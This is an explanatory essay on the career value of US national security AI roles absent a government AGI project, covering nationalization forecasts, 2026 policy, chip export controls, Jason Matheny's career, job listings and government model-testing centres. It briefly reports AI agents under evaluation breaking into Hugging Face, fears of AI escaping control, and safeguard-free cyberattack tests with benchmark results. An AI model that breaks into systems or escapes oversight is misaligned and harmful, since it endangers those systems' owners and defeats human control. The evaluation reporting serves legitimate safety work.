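# What National Security AI Careers Are Worth if No Government AGI Project Comes

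## What the bet is and which futures it covers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it. Many researchers, including some at these companies, fear that such systems could escape human control or help almost anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Some people who share this fear have taken jobs in defence and intelligence agencies, partly because they expect a government, most likely the American one, to eventually take over the companies' work or start its own AGI project, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. People who already had security clearances and the right colleagues could then help keep the project safe.

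As of December 2026, there is no government AGI project and private companies still train the most capable models, which is a reason to ask what national security AI careers are worth if that continues.

### Cleared roles

A cleared role is a job that requires a security clearance, the government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information. American clearances come in three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and access to the most sensitive intelligence requires further approval. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the candidate, who fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and investigators then check the answers. In *The US AI policy landscape*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates that getting a clearance takes from a few months to more than a year, and warns that illegal drug use or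 worrying foreign ties can make one harder to get.

The jobs are concentrated in a few places. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, protects the government's own, and runs an AI Security Center. The Central Intelligence Agency employs analysts who follow what foreign AI developers can do, among other things. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys and tests AI for the armed forces. The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Most White House jobs require a clearance too.

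One example of this work is a job posted in the summer of 2026 on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a listing for people who want to do good through their careers. The job, at Fort Belvoir, an army base in Virginia, was for a computer scientist to test and evaluate AI systems for national security uses, with a salary of $121,785 to $158,322 a year. Private employers also look for people with security clearances. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has advertised for a *US/National Security Specialist* in Washington who already has a clearance and at least three years in American intelligence or defence.

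### The bet

Someone who takes a cleared role partly for the sake of a future state project is betting on four things at once:

1. The US government will build AGI itself, or take over the companies' efforts.
2. It will staff or oversee the project with people who already hold clearances and know the agencies.
3. Some of those people will be able to change how carefully the project proceeds.
4. Outsiders could not get in fast enough once the project had begun.

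The drawbacks of the bet begin immediately. Applicants wait first for the job and then for the clearance. 80,000 Hours calls federal hiring slow, opaque and bureaucratic, with months of silence after an application. Much of the work is never made public, so it adds little to a record that outsiders can judge. People who have held clearances must also submit certain writing to the government before publishing it, which is known as prepublication review. The waiting also takes time from other work. A researcher who might have spent a year studying how to keep AI systems under control spends part of it waiting for a background investigation.

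How much the wait matters depends on how much time is left. 80,000 Hours reported in the autumn of 2026 that many technical staff at AI companies, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, believe it could become possible to hand AI research entirely to AI systems as early as 2027 or, failing that, in 2028 or 2029. If they are right, a year in the queue is a third or more of the period that matters. If AGI is fifteen years off, the same year makes little difference. The charity advises people who expect the key decisions within three to five years to choose AI-focused paths early, such as shorter degrees, fellowships like Horizon and TechCongress that place people in government quickly, or staff jobs in Congress, which often require only a bachelor's degree.

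80,000 Hours reviewed this career path in "AI safety in national security", which it listed on its blog in November 2026. Most of the review's case for the path could hold even if there were no state project and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in private hands indefinitely. The main argument is that defence spending influences what AI companies build, so people inside the national security agencies can push for or against particular safety features. The review adds that the US government has the means to defend against other actors' misuse of AI, which makes it one of the best places to work on the problem, and that many people find the work fulfilling, particularly if they want to serve their country.

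The reviewers weigh this against a serious risk of doing harm, for example by lending legitimacy to a dangerous use of AI. Most of the roles keep a person in the Washington area, many restrict lifestyle and personal expression, and a recruit may have no colleagues motivated mainly by AI safety. Most government posts require American citizenship, and recruits have to be comfortable working alongside the military and serving US interests specifically. Technical skill matters less than people tend to think, and clear writing and the ability to brief busy officials often matter more.

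The spending argument shows that the Pentagon has influence as a customer, but that influence comes from a vast budget that a junior analyst does not control. The Pentagon can also use this influence to get whatever it prefers, which may be fewer safeguards.

### Builder or buyer

People doubted the bet before the current boom. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, took questions online after an interview about AI risk, and a sceptic asked him whether careers in government AI policy made sense.

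The sceptic doubted the case for government careers for two reasons. First, governments would probably not become leading developers of AI. They could buy what they wanted from contractors, whereas they had to master nuclear weapons technology themselves. Outside the military, nations compete mostly through their economies, and the sceptic thought a government would compete better by backing domestic firms than by building AI in its own laboratories. Second, government careers look compelling if the intersection of AI and war matters most, but the sceptic saw little sign that AI was the best way to prevent terrible wars. To the sceptic, people already keen on AI seemed to have adopted the argument afterwards, as one more reason to do what they were doing.

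Garfinkel did not dispute the forecast about contractors, but he expected governments to become far more active once serious security threats appeared, even if companies did nearly all the research. He expected this especially if AI safety failures grew more damaging. Private actors cannot provide some remedies, such as binding safety rules, international agreements and research funding on an enormous scale. He thought governments would matter a great deal in most scenarios where AI governance work turns out to be very useful.

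The two were arguing about different claims, and both claims have held up fairly well. The American government in 2026 is a buyer of AI, and it is also far more involved in AI than it was in 2020. But Garfinkel's answer supports government work in general, not cleared roles in particular. Safety rules come from Congress and regulators, treaties largely from diplomats, and research money from science agencies and appropriators. Many of the people who do this work spend little of their time on secret material, and some need no clearance. The claim that governments will matter is a reason to work for the NSA only if intelligence and defence officials will run AI policy or the state will build AGI itself.

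### Forecasts of a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most influential version of that second premise in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

He expects the mood in Washington to change late and then fast, as it did in early 2020, when officials dismissed the danger of Covid until shortly before the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. In his scenario, AI capabilities keep jumping until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration speeds this up, perhaps a system that hacks critical infrastructure on its own or helps a novice make a bioweapon. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading companies might do the same. Around 2026 or 2027,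 the mood in Washington turns sombre and people there begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading companies then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress pays for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

He argues that the state cannot leave AGI to companies. No start-up could protect its models from an all-out Chinese espionage effort, and no chief executive should personally command what might be the strongest weapon in the world. Commercial rivals would race through the most dangerous period when they should slow down. Only a government could hold off hostile states and organise a nonproliferation regime.

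Aschenbrenner thinks the project is more likely to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and government that is in practice a national security project. He says it need not mean literal nationalization with researchers on the military payroll.

His picture also weakens the second link in the bet. The few hundred people at the centre of his project are company researchers. The state vets them, watches them and restricts their freedom to leave, but it does not replace them with career officials. Someone who had spent five years in an intelligence agency would more plausibly end up in security, vetting, liaison or oversight. These jobs could be influential, but they are some distance from the decisions about what to train and when to stop. A safety researcher who had stayed at a company might get a clearance too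 and end up closer to those decisions.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, made a similar proposal. Its leading recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It proposed multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating for AI goods in the system that decides whose defence orders suppliers fill first. So even the official body most openly in favour of a Manhattan Project pictured the government as a very large customer of private firms. Two years later, Congress has not set up such a programme.

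Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, also wrote in 2024, partly in reply to Aschenbrenner, and argued that the US government would take control piece by piece. They thought outright nationalization was improbable. The industry already had more than a trillion dollars of private money and tens of thousands of workers. Some of the companies were each worth over a trillion dollars and had integrated their AI labs into the rest of the business, so taking the lab would wreck the company. Policymakers who credit private competition for the American lead would fear losing that lead. The government could also get what it wanted more cheaply without nationalizing.

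Cheng and Katzke called the cheaper alternative to full nationalization "soft nationalization," and described thirteen groups of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. The government might place permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. It might require approval before a large training run, license developers, vet their customers, or put its own people on their boards, as it could with the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after 2008. The most severe option in one group is a single national agency that absorbs the leading AI teams. Cheng and Katzke did not rule that out, and they warned against committing to any one scenario.

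Both sides expect heavy state involvement and a large continuing role for companies, but they disagree about how quickly the state will step in and whether the companies will be merged. Aschenbrenner expects a sudden national effort under one command, while Cheng and Katzke expect separate companies under tightening controls. A sudden project would favour people who already have security clearances and are available when it starts. Gradual control would create a steady need, over years and across many agencies, for people who can test a model, write a contract or inspect a data centre, and some of them could join late.

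### Four futures

The possibilities sort into four:

- Government AGI project: a state-run or state-owned programme itself develops the most capable AI systems.
- Close state control: companies keep developing AI, but the state decides much through testing, contracts, secrecy or rules on who may use a model. Most of what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalization belongs here.
- Light state involvement: companies develop AI under voluntary commitments and ordinary law.
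- Agreed limits: governments halt frontier development or cap it tightly, by law or by international agreement.

The line between a government AGI project and close state control is the one most likely to cause confusion, because Aschenbrenner's joint venture could fall on either side. A workable test is who decides what the next model will be and when training starts. The venture is a government AGI project if officials decide, regardless of who owns the shares, and close state control if each company decides, subject to tests and permissions. Buying many AI systems for the army does not count as a government AGI project under this test.

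Governments might also agree to limit AI development, though the obstacles are partly technical. Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds tools to verify how AI chips are being used, told 80,000 Hours that if the United States and China agreed to pause frontier training next month, the only way to check compliance would be to shut data centres down entirely. He estimates that about 50 engineers worldwide work on verification. Intelligence agencies have long helped check compliance with arms agreements, so experience in jobs that require a security clearance might be worth a good deal in this future, even if nobody builds AGI in a secret facility.

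The world could also move from one of these four futures to another. Light state involvement could become close control after an accident, and close control could become a government AGI project after a war scare. This is the best argument for entering early, because someone who gets a clearance in quiet times will still have it when things change. The argument assumes that they stay, or at least keep the clearance current, through years of quiet that may never end.

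### Where things stand in December 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, is the closest thing to an official American position on who should build advanced AI. In it, President Trump tells the national security agencies to obtain the most advanced commercial models from several suppliers and adapt them. They may develop AI internally only where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. He also orders them to close the gap between the models the public can use and those their own staff can use, an order that would be unnecessary if the government were about to lead the field.

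The memorandum does give the government more control over its suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy, unless the agency grants a waiver. The memorandum also directs agencies to help willing companies protect their models by sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and running joint exercises that attack systems to find weaknesses. With these measures and the secret rules under which the government tests private models, parts of close state control are already in place.

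Two hiring provisions matter most to someone weighing a career. The president orders agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in technical AI staff quickly, and he asks for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts outside government whom officials can call on. If the reserve works, a researcher could stay at a university or a company and still be on call in an emergency, which would weaken the claim that only people who enter early will be present for important decisions. The reserve may not work, though, since reservists who need secret information will presumably need clearances as well.

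The administration relies on voluntary commitments from the companies. At the end of September 2026, Trump signed an accord with AI leaders that he called morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the signatories promised to monitor what their AI can do through strong internal controls, with internal teams to run the controls and an independent committee to supervise the teams. They also promised to cooperate with independent outside auditors.

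Trump then announced an AI "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI firms (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which opened a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The window closes on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control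 of and accountability for the models. They discussed no new laws or rules.

The Force's leadership matters for the value of a cleared role. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build the system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and other failures. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the accord. The Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISSI, has only about $15 million a year. So the United States has a light regime run by intelligence and defence officials, which partly supplies the premise missing from Garfinkel's answer. People who know how those departments work now have a route into AI policy, even with no state project in sight. It is less clear what they can do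 with it, because the Force has so far only rebuked companies for late reporting and has made no new rule to back this up.

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models do not reach into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. This is a nearly pure case of light state involvement, because the companies choose and pay their own auditors and there is no legal penalty for missing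 a deadline.

Congress could change that, though probably not soon. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November elections, and thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as protection against the theft of models and tighter controls on chip exports to China. Those would move AI development slightly towards close state control. Agreed limits look unlikely until Trump or many Republicans change their minds.

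These documents and meetings don't amount to a plan for a government AGI project, and the United States has no other public plan for one. The June memorandum does provide for a classified annex, and it orders a roadmap for high-security computing facilities that could one day house more than purchased software. A secret project is still hard to believe. To build better models than the companies do, the government would need hundreds of leading researchers and an enormous number of chips, and it would be difficult to hide the absence of either from the open market.

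Few forecasters publish odds on a state project, since they pay more attention to when AGI will arrive than to who will own it. Aschenbrenner's forecast is still the best known, and its window runs through 2028. Parts of his story have come true. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI later reported. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing American models. Aschenbrenner expected roughly these shocks to set off the project, but they instead led to an accord, a task force and a deadline for hiring auditors.

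That counts against his forecast but doesn't refute it, because he predicted that the government would be late and clumsy. He points out that more than two years passed between Einstein's warning letter to Roosevelt in 1939 and the full-scale bomb effort of December 1941. Still, on the present record, a state project before 2029 looks unlikely, and a gradual shift from light involvement to close control looks much more likely. That judgement would no longer hold if rival companies merged their research under a federal contract, Congress appropriated money on a wartime scale, or a few hundred well-known researchers moved to the same secure site.

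## Jason Matheny's career and the demand for former officials

Jason Matheny spent about nine years in an American intelligence agency, founded a think tank, worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that advises the government. No government AGI project existed during that time, so his career can help show what national security work yields without one.

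### From IARPA to RAND

Before he entered government, Matheny was director of research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Garfinkel later worked, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2009 he became a programme manager at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds ambitious research for the American spy agencies. One of his programmes paid outside teams to find better ways of combining many people's forecasts of world events.

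Matheny rose through two management posts to become IARPA's director. The job taught him how the agencies decide what research to buy. Most IARPA research is unclassified and researchers publish it openly, so he left after nine years with much more public work to show than an analyst writing secret assessments would have had. The job also brought him into AI policy. He co-chaired the task force that wrote the federal government's AI research plan in 2016, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body.

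In 2019 Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a think tank that studies how new technology, especially AI, affects security. He had also been an Assistant Director of National Intelligence, according to CSET's profile *Jason Matheny*. Someone with that title could plausibly promise donors and recruits that officials would read the work. CSET gave him a staff who could publish under their own names on the technology competition with China, which officials in Washington were starting to care about.

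The White House hired him in March 2021, the same month the AI commission made its recommendations. According to CSET, he was simultaneously a deputy assistant to the president, a deputy director of the White House science office, and the coordinator of technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and defence staff. He stayed for fifteen months and took over RAND in July 2022. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which Congress published for a hearing, credits him with leading White House policy on technology and national security.

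Each of Matheny's posts looks like good preparation for the next, but his biographies don't explain why anyone hired him. His years at IARPA were his only long stretch inside an intelligence agency, and his later jobs drew on his publications and management record as well as his clearance.

Matheny's career also led to a role in governing a frontier AI developer. In 2023, while he was at RAND, Anthropic named him one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a growing share of the company's board. Few officials have as much formal power over a private AI company. He stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

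### How the chip controls reached private developers

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips without a licence, which it would normally refuse. The rule covered chips that exceeded set limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips, including Nvidia's best processors of the time, the A100 and H100. It also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and it barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips without permission.

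Suppose a Chinese company wanted 10,000 H100s to train a model. Nvidia would have to apply to BIS for a license, even though a Taiwanese firm makes the chips, because US export rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. BIS would start from a presumption of denial. If it refused, the Chinese company would have to train on weaker chips, build a smaller model or find a way around the rule. The US government can therefore limit what private developers build even if it has no AI project of its own.

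This works because AI developers depend on inputs that few countries can supply. Matan Chorev, who oversees RAND's research on AI and other global risks, said in RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026) that no emerging power has the combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. He added that even the United States and China will still need outsiders for key resources and markets.

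CSET researchers had studied this dependence before the rule came out. In papers published between 2019 and 2021, Saif Khan and his colleagues argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make nearly all the most advanced chipmaking machines, should together refuse to sell them to China. China would then have to keep buying its best chips abroad, and the sellers could withhold them from particular users, such as the Chinese military. The 2022 rule went further on chips by restricting sales to all of China. The United States also acted alone at first, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023.

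It is hard to judge how much credit CSET deserves. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale of the most advanced machines to China, so officials knew about the choke point early on. Matheny left the White House four months before the rule appeared, and it is unclear how much of the preparation happened while he was there.

### What became of the controls

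Nvidia soon designed slower versions of its chips for the Chinese market, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. That month BIS also barred anyone from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover renting. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips.

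The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with conditions that varied by risk, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within export limits, in April 2025, but reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

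In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an improved version of the H100 and a better chip than those BIS had set out to block in 2022. BIS then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, among other conditions, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

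Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

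The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that, according to three people, Kessler had pushed BIS staff to clear H200 sales faster. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. The reporters found no sign of activity at its address, and Chinese corporate records tied its owners to a firm under American restrictions. Someone who joined BIS to enforce the 2022 rule may well have been under orders to relax it for much of 2026.

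Policy then swung back with a new rule on renting chips, in force since 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing capacity. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by frontier standards. Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American. The rule also formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, and with it a control on exporting the trained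 parameters of AI models.

For someone choosing a career, who wrote the November rule matters as much as what it says. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), read this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. They point out that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. A recruit could have joined BIS, which formally runs export controls, and still had no part in the decision, because the Treasury and the National Security Council made it.

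The controls still limit China's access to chips. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", and Nvidia announced the day after its release that it had stopped shipping even its licensed chips there. But some banned chips still get through. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical traces in leading Chinese open models, suggesting that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation that nobody may sell to China. That evidence is indirect, but it fits earlier claims by American officials about smuggling. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same week, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes a friendly summit that left the dispute unresolved.

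The chip controls are the best evidence in Matheny's career that security officials can shape private AI development on a large scale. They also show that such work can be undone quickly. The 2022 rule took years of analysis, but a president reversed a central part of it little more than three years later, after a meeting with Xi.

### Who hires former officials

Several senior officials have gone to frontier developers. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at CSET and then held the same coordinator's title at the NSC that Matheny once had, went to Anthropic to lead its national security policy after the Biden administration ended. People also move into government without years in intelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 for the AI Safety Institute.

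Companies hired Nakasone and Chhabra partly for their rank, so job advertisements are a better guide to what an analyst with four years at the NSA could expect. The most demanding post here is the one at Apollo Research mentioned earlier, *US/NatSec Specialist* (December 2025), which involves running the organisation's relations with the administration and the intelligence agencies. Palisade Research's *National Security Expert* is a similar post at a non-profit that warns about AI agents taking power from people, and the successful candidate will try to persuade national security officials to take that risk seriously. The third, *AI & National Security Lead* (March 2026), is at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology and has called for a ban on superintelligence.

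| Employer | Salary | Experience asked for | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $150,000–$240,000 | Six years of work, at least three in US intelligence | Must have held one, at any level |
| Palisade Research | $140,000–$180,000 | Intelligence, defence, regulatory or academic background, desired but not required | Not mentioned |
| Future of Life Institute | $133,869–$210,000 | Master's degree, a scholarly article, and a year each of risk research, contact with policymakers and public speaking | Not mentioned |

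People who know the security agencies are in demand. Apollo Research reserves the top of its salary range for exceptional candidates, such as those with more than a decade in intelligence or a record of drafting legislation. The salaries compare well with government pay. The testing job at Fort Belvoir, for example, offered at most $158,322.

A security clearance accounts for little of the demand for former officials. Apollo Research would accept even a past Confidential clearance, but it also wants a wide network and an up-to-date understanding of how the agencies, Congress and the White House make decisions. Palisade Research wants candidates who know how intelligence officers put together the president's daily briefing and can judge when to call on trusted contacts. According to its advertisement, Palisade is hiring because its head of policy, Dave Kasten, lacks recent experience inside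 government, though he has a background in national security contracting and once held a clearance. So this kind of career capital loses value, perhaps within a few years of leaving government.

The Future of Life Institute post suggests that some employers don't require government experience. A candidate could qualify with a master's degree and a short spell at a think tank, and the midpoint of the salary range, about $172,000, is higher than Palisade's $160,000. Three advertisements are too few to establish a market rate, and both Apollo and Palisade encourage people who don't meet every listed requirement to apply. Still, the advertisements make it hard to argue that this work requires years in an intelligence agency.

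These three organisations are not frontier developers either. They influence the companies from outside, by testing models or lobbying the government, and their specialists would spend most of their time talking to officials. OpenAI, which is a frontier developer, has advertised for a National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead in Washington on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The lead would run the company's work with government partners on testing what its models can do in cyberattacks, and use the findings to make decisions about risk. The board's summary lists duties but no requirements, though a former NSA officer would be a strong candidate. The same page listed an Anthropic job managing intelligence on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

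All of these jobs exist because the government is interested in frontier AI. If it lost interest, AI organisations would need fewer people who can explain the government to them. So the career capital is more valuable under close state control than under light state involvement, although the 2026 job advertisements show that it has some value even now.

### The careers nobody writes about

Judging national security careers by Matheny's is survivorship bias. IARPA has one director at a time, and few of the many people who have managed research programmes there, or of the thousands more who have spent their careers in the agencies around it, went on to run a think tank or hold three White House titles. People interested in AI safety hear about Matheny because he rose, and because he was a figure in their own circles who gave a talk on effective altruism in government in 2017.

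Matheny's career is weak evidence of how likely others are to succeed on the same path, or of how much the job contributed to his own success. To estimate the odds, a study would have to follow everyone who entered a cleared role in, say, 2015 because of AI risk and find out where they were ten years later, including those who left, stalled or lost interest. No such study seems to exist, and the secrecy of the work would make one difficult. Before he joined IARPA, Matheny had earned degrees in business and public health, held a research directorship, published a paper on human extinction and founded a non-profit to develop cultured meat. Someone like that would probably have done well in a university, a foundation or a company, so his success reflects his own ability at least as much as the value of the job.

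An able person still needs a setting where ability counts, and it is hard to name another employer in 2009 that would have given a researcher with Matheny's concerns a large budget and, in time, a seat on a congressional commission about AI. But few people in Washington thought about AI risk then, so one person who did could go far. The field is much more crowded in 2026, and a new recruit would compete with many others who have the same idea. Matheny's setting therefore helps explain his success, but it is a less reliable guide to how well a new recruit would do.

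### Faster routes

Candidates can also get most of what the advertisements ask for elsewhere, such as on a congressional staff. 80,000 Hours reports that a strong congressional staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, and that three years on a congressional staff often signals more applied know-how than three years at a think tank. Staffers also get broad portfolios early, so they meet many people who will later be influential. But entry-level pay is poor, the hours are long, and a staffer almost always has to pick a party and stay with it. Staffers also lose much of their influence when their party loses its majority. A civil servant in an intelligence agency avoids that problem and keeps the job through a change of president.

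Think tanks teach people to write for officials, and new administrations recruit from them. 80,000 Hours notes that junior researchers sometimes get their first political job by following a senior colleague into government. But think tank researchers work at a distance from decisions, and most of their proposals are never adopted. Chorev moved in the other direction, joining RAND after serving as second in charge of the State Department's policy planning staff, so RAND gained someone who knew how officials use research.

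A job at a frontier developer gives a technical person daily experience with the most advanced models, which neither Congress nor an agency can offer. Some company staff also get clearances, so taking such a job doesn't rule out classified work later.

Experience at an intelligence agency is better preparation for jobs that require inside knowledge of how the agencies work, such as the Apollo post. 80,000 Hours also calls a clearance a highly valuable credential, but the specific benefit it names is being more competitive for other cleared roles, which matters only if those roles are good in themselves. Its better argument for starting early is that crises open policy windows, short periods when large changes are possible. When COVID-19 hit, long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers almost overnight, while people who switched to the subject after the pandemic began were often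 too late. Wiblin expects a similar window after the next serious AI accident and wants people to draft legislation for it now.

Both arguments support preparing early, though not necessarily in an intelligence agency. The biosecurity specialists needed expertise and a reputation, which they could build in public. Matheny took about nine years to go from programme manager to founder of CSET. Anyone who thinks the important decisions will come by 2029 has time for two or three years in Congress, but not for a career like his.

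## The American and British centres that test AI models

Anyone who cannot wait nine years for influence can already work on AI safety for a government, even though no state AGI project is in sight. The United States and Britain each run a small public body whose staff test the most capable private models, often before the companies release them. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model, so their influence depends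 on what they find and who learns of it.

### How a test works

Testing of a private model starts with the developer's consent, which in the American system means signing a voluntary agreement with the centre and sharing information about the model with its staff. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI reached such agreements with those three companies in May 2026, and that its staff would test the models in classified environments. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and the centre has renegotiated them to fit Trump's AI Action Plan.

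Testers need a version of the model that shows its full ability. Publicly sold models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, and separate filters catch others, so a test of the public version would measure refusals as much as skill. In July 2026, the American and British centres ran cyber tests on American models with those outer safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot get models in that state, and access to them is one of the main attractions of the job.

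Those tests appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a short joint report published a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best Chinese model. It never reached the last stage, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

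The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and the centres estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once, while the two best models finished it six and seven times.

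Ten attempts are too few to rank the two leaders reliably, because a model with an even chance of success each time would score six or seven about a third of the time. The same model would score one or zero only about 1% of the time, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders is probably real. The simulated network is also an easier target than a well-run company's. It has no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the end. The centres concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

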